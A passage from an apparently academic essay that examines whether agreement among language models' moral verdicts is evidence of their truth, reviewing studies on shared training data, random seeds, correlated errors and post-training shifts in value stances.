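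Developers also share preference data. UltraFeedback, a public dataset released in 2023, contains replies from a range of models, with scores from GPT-4. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, built on Mistral's model, and the Allen Institute used it to train Tulu 2, built on Llama 2. Both models therefore learned to produce the kinds of replies that GPT-4 scored highly.

Human graders bring shared conventions too. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT announced in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the annotation firm Scale AI, which has also worked for Google and Meta. OpenAI gave them written guidelines on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless. It also screened applicants, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better. Even after this screening, the graders agreed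 with one another only about 73% of the time.

Training tends to hide such disagreement. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) points out that developers train modern systems towards a single "ground truth" for an "average" user. The usual mathematics shows how strong the effect could be. A reward model fitted to graders who prefer reply A to reply B 70% of the time gives A the higher score, with e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 70/30. If the developer then trains the language model as far as the penalty for moving away from its starting point allows, the odds of A over B become:

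starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and 0.1 is a common value. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, the odds of A become (70/30)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

Suppose A says that a man was wrong to read his teenage daughter's diary, and B says that he was entitled to. A second company's graders prefer A only 60% of the time. Its model will still give A with odds of (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. Anyone who asked both models would nearly always see them agree, and could not tell that three or four graders in every ten sided with the father. Real training stops short of this ideal result, and developers vary the penalty, but the direction of the effect is clear, and two groups of graders need only lean the same way for their models to look unanimous.

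*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different developers vary systematically in how much weight they give to each moral foundation. The paper suggests that post-training is responsible but cannot show it. It also reports that most models leaned the same way, giving more weight to the foundations liberals emphasize, and less to those conservatives emphasize, than a representative sample of Americans did.

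### What the companies do not disclose

All the detailed evidence about shared data comes from open models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the training data in general terms: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and text generated by Anthropic itself. It doesn't name the datasets or the labelling firms.

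An outsider cannot find out whether two companies hired the same firm in the same month, or whether one company's corpus includes thousands of pages written by the other's model. The web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and crawlers collect it along with everything else, so even companies that tried to keep their training separate would still pick up some of each other's output.

### Runs that differ only in the seed

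We know more about what happens when only the random seed changes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 small language models and added them to five existing ones, giving ten models with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same English corpus of 300 billion tokens.

The seed made little difference to the models' overall scores on multiple-choice tests. The only exceptions among the fifty runs were two at the largest size, where training error jumped suddenly and accuracy dropped.

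But models with similar scores often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, it was only about 0.5. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly over the options, that means two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If moral verdicts varied this much, many of them would be unsafe. However, models this small have to guess on many questions, and guesses depend more on the seed than knowledge does.

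Agreement between seeds was highest around training step 1,000 of 143,000, at a kappa of about 0.7, when the models had barely begun to do better than random. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models had all settled on the same wrong default answer.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds in more detail. They compared two runs' next-token probabilities, p and q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

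For the first 16 steps or so, every run gives all tokens roughly equal probability. The runs then become much more alike until about step 256, because they are all learning how common each word is and ignoring the context. They move apart until about step 2,000, as each starts to use context in its own way. After that they slowly become more similar again. The larger models do this faster, and the smallest end training about as far apart as they began. Each model's predictions of real text improve throughout, so runs can agree because they have all learned something crude, and can agree less as they improve.

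At the end of training, the runs agreed most on common words and function words such as "the" and "must", and less on rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. "Wrong" is an adjective, but we can't infer from the average agreement on all adjectives whether two runs would judge a theft differently.

The models in both studies are very small by current standards and had no post-training, and neither study asked them for moral verdicts. Van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias, which varied considerably between seeds, but they attribute this to poor tests. Nobody seems to have published a study that trains a model repeatedly with different seeds and compares the moral verdicts. Such a study would need to ask each model each question several times, since the same model can also give different verdicts when asked twice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, DeepSeek's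 model had an average normalized entropy of 0.157, about three times as high as GPT-4.1's or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The closest study is about cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Some biases hardly changed with the seed, while others were nearly absent with one seed and strong with another.

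Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned each pretrained model on the data meant for the other. If the biases came from the fine-tuning data, models that shared those data should have had similar biases, but they mostly did not. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when a grouping is uninformative and 1 when the groups are perfectly distinct. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. All three scores are low, but only the grouping by pretrained model was statistically significant. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other people showed the same pattern.

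If moral verdicts behave like anchoring, overlap between two companies' pretraining corpora matters more than differences in their fine-tuning. They may not, because developers deliberately train models to give acceptable moral answers and seldom train them to resist anchoring. The two pretrained models in the experiment differed in both architecture and corpus, so it is unclear which was responsible.

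Even a perfect seed study would miss some errors that come from the sample of training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates these from errors that come from the seed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a particular case wrong. If three models learn from separate samples, the chance that all of them get it wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they share one sample and that sample is the source of the mistake, the chance stays at 20%, and retraining with new seeds barely reduces it.

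A rare group of people can be missing from the training data by chance. If one case in 1,000 concerns this group, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. Collecting 5,000 cases reduces that chance to 0.7%. Every model trained on a sample without these cases lacks evidence about the group, whatever its random seed.

More data would help less in ethics. Cohen and colleagues prove their main results assuming that every example is labeled correctly. The labels in moral writing are people's opinions, so a sample five times as large would still contain any mistake that nearly all the writers make.

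### When two models are both wrong

Researchers can look for dependence between companies' models more directly on factual questions, because the answers are known. Accurate models will often agree because they are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

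They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figure assumes that a model that answers wrongly picks at random among the wrong options. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded that figure, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

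Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree more often on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Predicted agreement there rose from about 60% to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. More accurate models had more correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

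This is a reason to doubt that agreement will become better evidence as models improve. It also affects training and testing in which a model grades answers. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A company that uses another company's model to choose between replies may be rewarding the mistakes the two models share.

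Different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

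That conclusion is premature, because independent guesses can have highly correlated errors. Suppose two forecasters know only that about 40% of the events in question happen. Each answers 0.4 plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or about 0.86. This is higher than the figure for the three models. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, and the comparison is fair only if the questions and error measures were similar.

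### What independence would look like

The same doubt applies to the leaderboards. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Australia and the wrong options are Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Most people who get it wrong say Sydney, without needing to copy each other. If 75% of them choose Sydney and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two strangers who are both wrong will give the same answer 59% of the time. If the wrong options on HELM are typically as unequal as this, two models that are both wrong could give the same answer about 60% of the time even if their errors were independent.

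*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that we can't judge whether models agree too much without a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and that this baseline depends on what we take into account. The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are each right 70% of the time, they should be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). But suppose half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 45% right. The models are still independent on every question, but they are now both right or both wrong on about 70% of the test.

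In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a method psychologists use to design exams. It gives each model j an ability θ and each question i two numbers. One number, d, represents how easy the question is, and the other, a, how sharply it distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct response is then

Φ(a_i × θ_j + d_i)

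where Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method could also learn that Sydney is a tempting mistake. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether what remained was correlated between models.

Correlations on both leaderboards were strong in the analysis that ignored difficulty, as in the earlier studies. In the analysis that included difficulty, they were much weaker, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this evidence, much of the apparent dependence arises simply because the same questions are easy for different models and the same mistakes are likely.

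Their second experiment shows why we shouldn't accept that too readily. The method infers difficulty only from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will simply look hard.

To test this, Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes, and the rest were of two other types. When the researchers analysed the random forests alone, the forests seemed to have almost no excess correlation, because the method had classed most cases as either very easy or very hard when many were easy or hard only for random forests. As the researchers added the other types, and then 25 artificial models that were right or wrong at random, the difficulty estimates became less extreme and the correlation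 among the forests appeared. The same thing happened on HELM when they started with only OpenAI's models and gradually added models from other companies.

The low correlations in the first experiment may mean that the models really are independent once we allow for difficulty, or that they are so alike that the method cannot detect their dependence. For HELM, Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which is right. The Hugging Face models are more varied and give a clearer result. They form two clusters, which correspond to who built the models and what they built them from. Differences in skill between subjects do not explain these clusters, so Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real dependence among the models.

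There is also a proof that no statistical test alone can show whether the models are independent. For any pattern of agreement, some set of hidden features of the questions would explain it even if the models were independent. Researchers can therefore explain away any amount of dependence by adding such features, but they will find it everywhere if they add none. They have to decide beforehand, from what is known about the questions and the models, which agreement needs no further explanation.

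### Questions without an answer key

Kim and colleagues' method starts from the questions that both models got wrong. In ethics, we cannot identify those questions without first deciding which moral verdicts are false.

The method Jo and colleagues used also relies on right and wrong answers, but we could adapt it by recording whether each model condemns an act. Then θ would measure how severe a model is in general, and d would measure how readily the models condemn that act. The professional's theft from the supermarket would have a very high d, because all five of Madur's models condemned it.

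But it would be hard to know what a high or low d meant. Suppose all five models give the verdict that a woman is wrong to let her frail father go hungry, and that a woman with a spare room may put her frail father in a care home. Both questions may be easy, or the second verdict may come from a corpus written largely in countries where care homes are ordinary, and from graders who live there. The figures would be the same either way, and we can't look up the right verdict to find out whether the models share a bias, as we could if they all gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

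More varied models would help with part of the problem. Suppose we added several models trained mainly on Confucian writing about the duties of children, and they condemned the woman who used the care home. The estimate for that question would become less extreme, and the original five might show up as a cluster, as the random forests did. We would learn that their agreement depends on something they share and the new models lack. We still wouldn't know who was right, because the five could be biased in favour of care homes or the new models could be biased against them. And if the old and new models had the same bias about some other question, adding the new ones would not reveal it.

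Choosing the baseline carefully does not avoid the problem either. Someone who finds the care home question easy will expect independent models to agree about it, while someone who suspects a bias will treat the same agreement as a sign of dependence. If the question were factual, they could settle their argument by finding out the answer. Here, they would have to settle the moral question before deciding whether the models were independent. This is circular, because they asked about independence to learn whether the models' agreement could help settle that question.

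Results on factual questions probably understate how dependent moral verdicts are across training runs. Those results show some real dependence on one leaderboard and are unresolved on the other. A developer who notices that a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia can mark the answer wrong and train the mistake away, but the only check of that kind on the care home verdict is the graders' opinions.

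## What happens to value judgments when the training data change

If the models' verdict on care homes comes from their shared training, it should change when the training changes. New seeds cannot test this, because every new run still uses the same corpus and the same graders. Similarly, if all the clocks in a village agree, they may be right, or everyone may set them by the church bell. We could not find out which by having the villagers set their clocks again, because the clocks would agree in either case. We would learn more by ringing the bell an hour late and checking whether the clocks change with it.

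A model that copies its training data will change its verdicts to match new data, whereas a model with some way of working out the right answer should keep at least some of its old verdicts. Replacing a whole pretraining corpus is expensive, so the best-controlled experiments change only the much smaller post-training dataset.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, started with questions the Pew Research Center asked Americans in surveys between 2017 and 2021, and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This gave them 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided college graduates from people with no more than a high school education, and 104 that divided evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They held back half of each set entirely.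 For each remaining question, they made 25 reworded versions for training and kept the original wording for testing.

They then varied whose answers the training examples contained. Each corpus had eleven versions, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and the other group's answers made up the rest. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same.

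The researchers trained three models that had only been pretrained: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. All five versions of the training began with fine-tuning on the example answers, and one included nothing else. The other four added direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model produces several answers and the algorithm reinforces those that score above their average. Two of these four used both methods, in opposite orders.

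If a model gives the Democratic answer on D questions and the Republican answer on R, its Democratic agreement score is D/(D + R). A score of 0.5 means it gives each party's answer equally often. In one series, Llama models fine-tuned on the eleven mixtures scored from 0.00 to 0.99. The model trained only on Republican answers scored 0.00, the one trained on an even mixture scored 0.51, and the one trained only on Democratic answers scored 0.98.

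Liu and colleagues also repeated the training on the party questions with three different seeds, which changed things like the order of the examples. The typical spread in the score across seeds was 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the model and the type of training. Someone who varied only the seed would therefore have found both the Republican and the Democratic verdicts stable.

### Agreement on opposite answers

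The models usually exaggerated the imbalance in their data. In the eight uneven mixtures between the two extremes, the larger group supplied 75% of the answers on average. After fine-tuning alone, the models sided with that group considerably more often:

| Questions that divide people by | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Education | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| Religion | 88% | 92% | 92% |

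This is partly because the researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 60–40 split perfectly would give the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question, so its recorded answer would always be the Democratic one. When the researchers compared the full probabilities, the exaggeration shrank but did not disappear. It shrank most after fine-tuning alone.

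The three families' averages in this table are very close. Similar averages can hide disagreement about particular questions, but here that disagreement must be limited. On the party questions, the models departed from the larger group's answer about 11%, 10% and 8% of the time. Even if no two departed on the same question, all three would give the same answer to about 70% of the questions.

Models from three developers largely agreed on Republican answers when most of the training examples were Republican, and on Democratic answers when most were Democratic. If a question has one right answer, the models agreed on a wrong one in at least one of these cases. They showed no overall tendency to favour one side, with scores on the party questions between 0.50 and 0.52 when averaged over all the mixtures and types of training. This is compatible with true answers being easier to teach than false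 ones, because each party may be right about some of the questions.

The three model families' verdicts were less similar after some of the longer kinds of training. When GRPO followed fine-tuning, Llama and OLMo sided with the larger group 86% and 88% of the time, but Qwen only 77%. In one case, on the education questions, Qwen sided with the larger group less often than the answers in its training data did. Training on the same data therefore does not guarantee the same verdicts, although it shifted all three families in the same direction.

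### Untrained questions, reasoning and pressure

The training also affected answers to the questions that Liu and colleagues had held back. These answers moved towards those of the group that supplied more of the examples, but less than the answers to the trained questions did, and they changed little once either group's share passed about 70%. For the pairs of opposed Llama models that the researchers later used as teachers, the average gap in agreement scores was 63 points on the trained questions and 29 on the held-back ones. A developer could therefore change a model's verdict on a subject that the training examples never mention.

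In another version of the experiment, the models learned to reason before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote a short first-person argument for each group's answer, and these arguments became part of the training examples. The exaggeration mostly disappeared, so a model trained on 70% Democratic answers gave Democratic answers roughly 70% of the time. But the models still did not move towards one set of answers, as they might if reasoning led to the truth. This was a weak test of that idea, because the training supplied ready-made arguments for both conclusions. A fairer test would be to train models on one-sided answers without arguments and then let them reflect.

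The researchers also tried to get the Llama models to change their answers, for example by adding to the prompt that most people, or researchers who study the question, give the other party's answer. Among models that had been through two rounds of training, those that favoured the Republicans after both rounds almost never changed their answers, those that favoured the Democrats after both did so on 2% of questions, and those that were neutral after both did so on 21%. Models with opposite verdicts can thus be similarly resistant to changing them, so this resistance is poor evidence that a verdict is correct.

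Early training could be hard to undo. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced corpus always brought a one-sided model back to the middle. But when the researchers applied DPO and then GRPO, some models never reached the middle, whatever mixture the final stage used. This happened with four of eleven starting points for Llama, five for Qwen and eight for OLMo. If a verdict stays the same when the final-stage data change, that may be only because earlier data had already determined it.

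### The order of the options

These results have a serious weakness. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. For example, if option 4 meant "very helpful" in training and "very harmful" in the test, a model trained to answer 4 tended to keep answering 4, which now expressed the opposite opinion. Replacing the numbers with letters, while keeping the options in their original order, weakened the effect only slightly after fine-tuning alone, but much more after most of the longer kinds of training. The models may have learned the right option's position in the list more than an opinion.

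Models with ordinary post-training have a similar fault. About half the time, on average, three of them chose a different answer with the reversed list than with the other formats.

We should therefore hesitate to say that a few thousand examples gave these models a new moral outlook. But that doubt does not support treating agreement as evidence of truth. If three models all choose option 4 because their training rewarded it, they still agree because of a common cause, and someone who saw only the answers could easily mistake the agreement for a shared moral view.

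### Stances in the models' own words

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with numbered options by letting models answer in their own words. They collected 550 questions on eleven topics, including abortion, climate change and immigration, and asked each model every question five times. GPT-4o then judged how supportive, opposed or neutral each answer was toward the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

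The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained models on one of two public datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, while Alpaca contains tasks and replies that a language model generated. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach a view about immigration.

WildChat and Alpaca had different effects on the models' stances. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability came close to its peak in the first tenth of training. When the same starting model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only one point, while that of a supportive answer rose by 15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% of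 those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

This change is smaller than the difference between the Republican and Democratic models, since neither dataset turned the model against immigration. A neutral answer may also reflect caution more than opinion. But this experiment is closer to what developers do. A developer who picked one of these datasets because it was cheaper or had longer conversations would also have picked a stance on immigration without meaning to. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the model that wrote its replies. If several companies fine-tuned their models on the same chatbot's replies, that alone could make all the models neutral about immigration.

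Itzhak and colleagues found that pretraining influenced cognitive biases such as anchoring more than fine-tuning did. But the example answers used in fine-tuning seem to have a large effect on stances on public issues.

Preference optimization on two widely used datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, although they found that one algorithm, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, where preferred and rejected replies mostly differ in style or length and seldom in stance.

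To test this explanation, they generated a supporting and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts and always marked the same side as the winner. DPO now strongly reinforced support for immigration when the supporting replies won, but it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when the opposing replies won. PPO, an older algorithm that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, changed almost nothing with the same data. Preference data can therefore change a model's stance, but how much depends on the algorithm and on what the model learned before. If a company's graders seldom choose between opposed moral views, its model will probably keep most of the stances it learned from the company's example answers.

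### Opinions that pass through unrelated data

Liu and colleagues also tested whether distillation passes on a teacher model's opinions when the training data contain no opinion questions. They used pairs of Llama models with opposing leanings as teachers and had each answer 5,000 pronoun puzzles, exam questions or math problems. They then trained small student models from three model families on the answers.

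The students of opposed teachers ended up with slightly different opinions. The teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 63 points on the trained questions, and their students' scores differed by 1.5 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Llama and 5.6 for OLMo. On a test of 100 questions, these gaps are between one and six answers, no more than a new seed could change in the larger models. But the average gap went in the expected direction for every student family, every subject of the teachers' answers and every type of teacher training, so chance doesn't explain the gaps very well.

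Some of the transfer could come from a habit of choosing certain option numbers. On the pronoun puzzles, one teacher chose option 1 up to 65 percentage points more often than its opposite did. But the students' opinions also differed after they had learned from worked solutions to mathematical problems, which have no numbered options. The practical effect of such small gaps is unclear. Still, if a company bought another model's mathematical solutions to train its own model, that training could pass on a little of the other model's moral leaning even if the company removed every sentence about right and wrong.

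### Models trained on old text

A more demanding test would replace the pretraining corpus as well. Some researchers have done this for other purposes by training models only on text from before a certain date. For example, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). We could ask such models whether child labour is acceptable or whether a husband may beat his wife. If models trained on the same text all answered yes, they would have converged on a verdict that nearly everyone now rejects.

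There is little direct evidence yet about how moral verdicts change with the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one produced what looked like population research, with invented and contradictory figures. Given a neutral opening from a news report, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The hostile passage shows that a prompt can elicit the prejudice, but this prompt invited it, and continuing a newspaper column is not the same as judging an act.

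*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) is more closely related to moral verdicts. In this study, 240 people predicted whether a model would call contested situations good, bad or neither. Some predicted the answers of Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1930, and the rest predicted those of GPT-5.5. People in the Talkie group became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past. Perhaps they found Talkie's answers worse than they had expected, but this is only indirect evidence about Talkie's verdicts, because the experiment measured changes in the participants' beliefs.

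Keeping later ideas out is also hard. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie can name the American president in 1936, and that post-training with feedback from a modern AI model brings in modern habits. To avoid this, they built their own model's example answers almost entirely from words in the old documents. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that surviving texts are a biased sample of what people in the past did, and that a model of the texts may not be a model of the people who wrote them. This matters to historians but less for testing convergence, where we want to know whether the verdicts follow the corpus, even if it misrepresents its period.

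### Objections

A defender of the models could say that the survey questions are a poor guide to moral judgment. Some concern policy or personal experience, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that divide Americans. The results don't show that training on 2,500 examples could make a model say that a well-off person may steal from a supermarket. The verdict that such theft is wrong has much more support in the pretraining corpus and would probably be harder to change.

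But a verdict's resistance to change would not be a sign of moral insight either. If models copy what they read, verdicts should be hardest to change when nearly everyone who wrote about the subject agreed. To tell copying from insight in such cases, we would have to change the pretraining corpus too. The experiments are most informative about contested questions, which are also the ones on which people are most likely to want advice.

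The models were also small, at 3 to 8 billion weights, and the best current models are far more capable. A more capable model might detect that its examples support a bad conclusion, but it might also learn more exactly what they teach. We can't tell from either study which effect would be greater.

No company would train an assistant only on Republican answers, but a much smaller change in the data was enough to reverse the balance. When the share of Democratic answers rose from 40% to 60%, the fine-tuned Llama model's agreement score went from 0.26 to 0.72. Replacing one firm of graders with another could plausibly change the data that much. Whether such a run counts as nearby, and so bears on the safety of a verdict, depends on how we describe the method of training.

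People, like models, would judge differently if they had learned from different sources. A planter's son who grew up around slavery in 1800 might have condemned it if he had grown up in a Quaker family, but we don't conclude that the Quakers were just repeating what they had heard. Someone who learned chemistry in 1750 would have believed that burning wood releases a substance called phlogiston, but this is no reason to doubt modern chemistry. Relying on an education does no harm if the facts shaped it or if the person can correct it later.

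Chemists corrected their error by weighing substances before and after burning them. A planter's son could change his mind about slavery after listening to an escaped slave, and a few did. The Llama model trained only on Republican answers did not keep the Democratic answer to any question it was trained on. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the model's training rewarded imitation and did not require it to object.

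The objection shows that we cannot dismiss a model's verdict merely because different training data would have changed it. But agreement across training runs still does not support the verdict, just as nine brothers who also defended slavery would not have strengthened the planter's son's case.

### If a verdict survived the change

Suppose researchers trained models from scratch on writing from opposed moral traditions, and every model still condemned betraying a friend for money. This would be much more impressive than agreement across seeds, because it would count against the idea that the models had copied one tradition's opinions. It would also show that the verdict, if true, was safe across a much wider range of training runs.

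The models would still have similar learning algorithms, and writing from any tradition describes people who feel pain, need help and resent betrayal. Those natural facts might be enough to produce the verdict. A naturalist who thinks wrongness consists in such facts could reasonably say that the models had detected it.

A non-naturalist could not say the same, since on her view the natural facts produced the verdict and wrongness had no causal role. She would again need a third factor, such as the harm to the friend. The experiment might show that the harm produces the verdict, but she would need a moral argument that the harm makes the betrayal wrong.

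## Where frontier models agree and disagree on moral questions

As far as outsiders know, no company has trained its main models on opposed moral traditions, so the training of the models now on sale probably overlaps a good deal. Comparing them is still useful, because different explanations of their agreement lead us to expect different patterns.

If models track the moral truth, they should agree even on questions that divide the public, since the right answer doesn't depend on public opinion. If they imitate human consensus, they should agree and disagree on the same questions people do. If their agreement comes from similar post-training, they could also agree on questions that divide the public, because graders at every company like the same sort of answer. They would probably also explain their answers in similar language.

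| Explanation | Cases on which people agree | Cases that divide people | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models track the truth | Models agree with people | Models still agree with one another | Reasons suit the details of each case |
| Models imitate human consensus | Models agree with people | Models disagree, as people do | Reasons are as varied as people's |
| Models had similar post-training | Models agree with people | Models agree wherever graders' preferences did | Reasons are alike across models and narrower than people's |

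Verdicts on easy cases can't help us choose among the three explanations, because all three predict the same result. Their predictions for divided questions are less definite than the table suggests. Models might track moral truth well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, as students do with algebra problems. Imitation could also produce agreement on a divided question if most writers in every company's corpus favored the same answer.

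### A hundred scenarios and five models

Madur's 100 scenarios include 15 trolley problems and 10 contemporary policy dilemmas, along with reworded pairs and sets of three like the supermarket thefts. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. With extended reasoning off or at its minimum, they had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the models' disagreement to the disagreement expected if their verdicts were shuffled at random, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. We calculate from Madur's other figures that two of the models picked at random gave the same verdict on about 90% of the scenarios.

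Madur then separated the 79 unanimous scenarios from the 21 disputed ones. Alpha is 1 on the 79 by definition. Because Madur selected the other 21 for disagreement, alpha was bound to be low on them, and it is 0.08, close to the 0 expected by chance. Even if only one model had dissented on each, and the verdicts across the 21 scenarios had divided evenly between "permissible" and "not permissible", alpha would have been only about 0.2.

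Five models make ten pairs, of which six agree when the vote is 4–1 and four agree when it is 3–2. The 21 disputed scenarios averaged 5.4 agreeing pairs, which implies fifteen 4–1 votes and six 3–2 votes. That split averages 5.43, and no other combination rounds to 5.4. Madur prints the votes on 13 of the 21 scenarios, and they are consistent with this split, with nine at 4–1 and four at 3–2.

If each question has one right answer, there are at least as many errors as dissenting votes. At least 15 + 12 = 27 of the 105 verdicts that the models gave on these scenarios were therefore wrong, or about a quarter. (Madur doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the published averages.) The number would be 78 if the majority was wrong every time. With at least 27 errors among five models, at least one model was wrong on six or more of the 21 questions. Someone who thinks there is no single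 right answer about, say, desecrating a flag can leave that scenario out, which lowers the minimum number of errors from 27 to 25.

There is no such minimum for the 395 verdicts on the unanimous scenarios.

Each of the five models was the lone dissenter in at least one of the printed votes, so no single bad model can be responsible for all the errors on the disputed scenarios. Only Gemini's verdict allowed pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Only Claude returned "not permissible" on a scenario about inheritance tax, and only DeepSeek did so on one about consensual cannibalism.

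In all four printed 3–2 votes, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict, as did the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. Gemini's verdict gave one pair the majority. It joined the Chinese models in permitting the act in two trolley problems, and it joined Claude and GPT-5.5 in permitting the desecration of a flag and the sale of body parts. If all ten possible 3–2 splits were equally likely, we would find two pairs that each agreed in all four votes only about 2% of the time. Four votes are a very small sample, and the other two 3–2 votes could break the pattern. If it holds, though, these verdicts depend partly on who trained the model, which we would not expect if the verdicts tracked the truth.

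Agreement on the policy dilemmas is harder to explain as imitation, because they cover subjects that divide people, such as predictive policing, heritable gene editing, geoengineering, autonomous weapons and back doors in encryption. Madur's discussion includes several of these among the disputed scenarios, but the full list of 21 disputed scenarios contains only one policy dilemma, about a race between AI safety and AI capability. If the list is right, the five models were unanimous on the other nine policy dilemmas.

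This result is consistent both with the models tracking moral truth and with graders everywhere rewarding the same cautious answer. But a scenario can also make a divisive subject easy to judge, for example by describing a weapon that nobody can switch off. We would need to know how the public judges these nine scenarios before saying that the models agree on questions that divide people.

### Whether reasoning brings the models together

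If models track the truth and think well, more time to think should bring their verdicts closer together. When Madur turned extended reasoning on, the average number of pairs of models that agreed on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, decreased on four and stayed the same on seven. Taken alone, this result is statistically significant (p = 0.026). But Madur made about 20 comparisons, and the simplest correction for that many requires a p-value below 0.0025. As Madur acknowledges, the result is not significant after correction.

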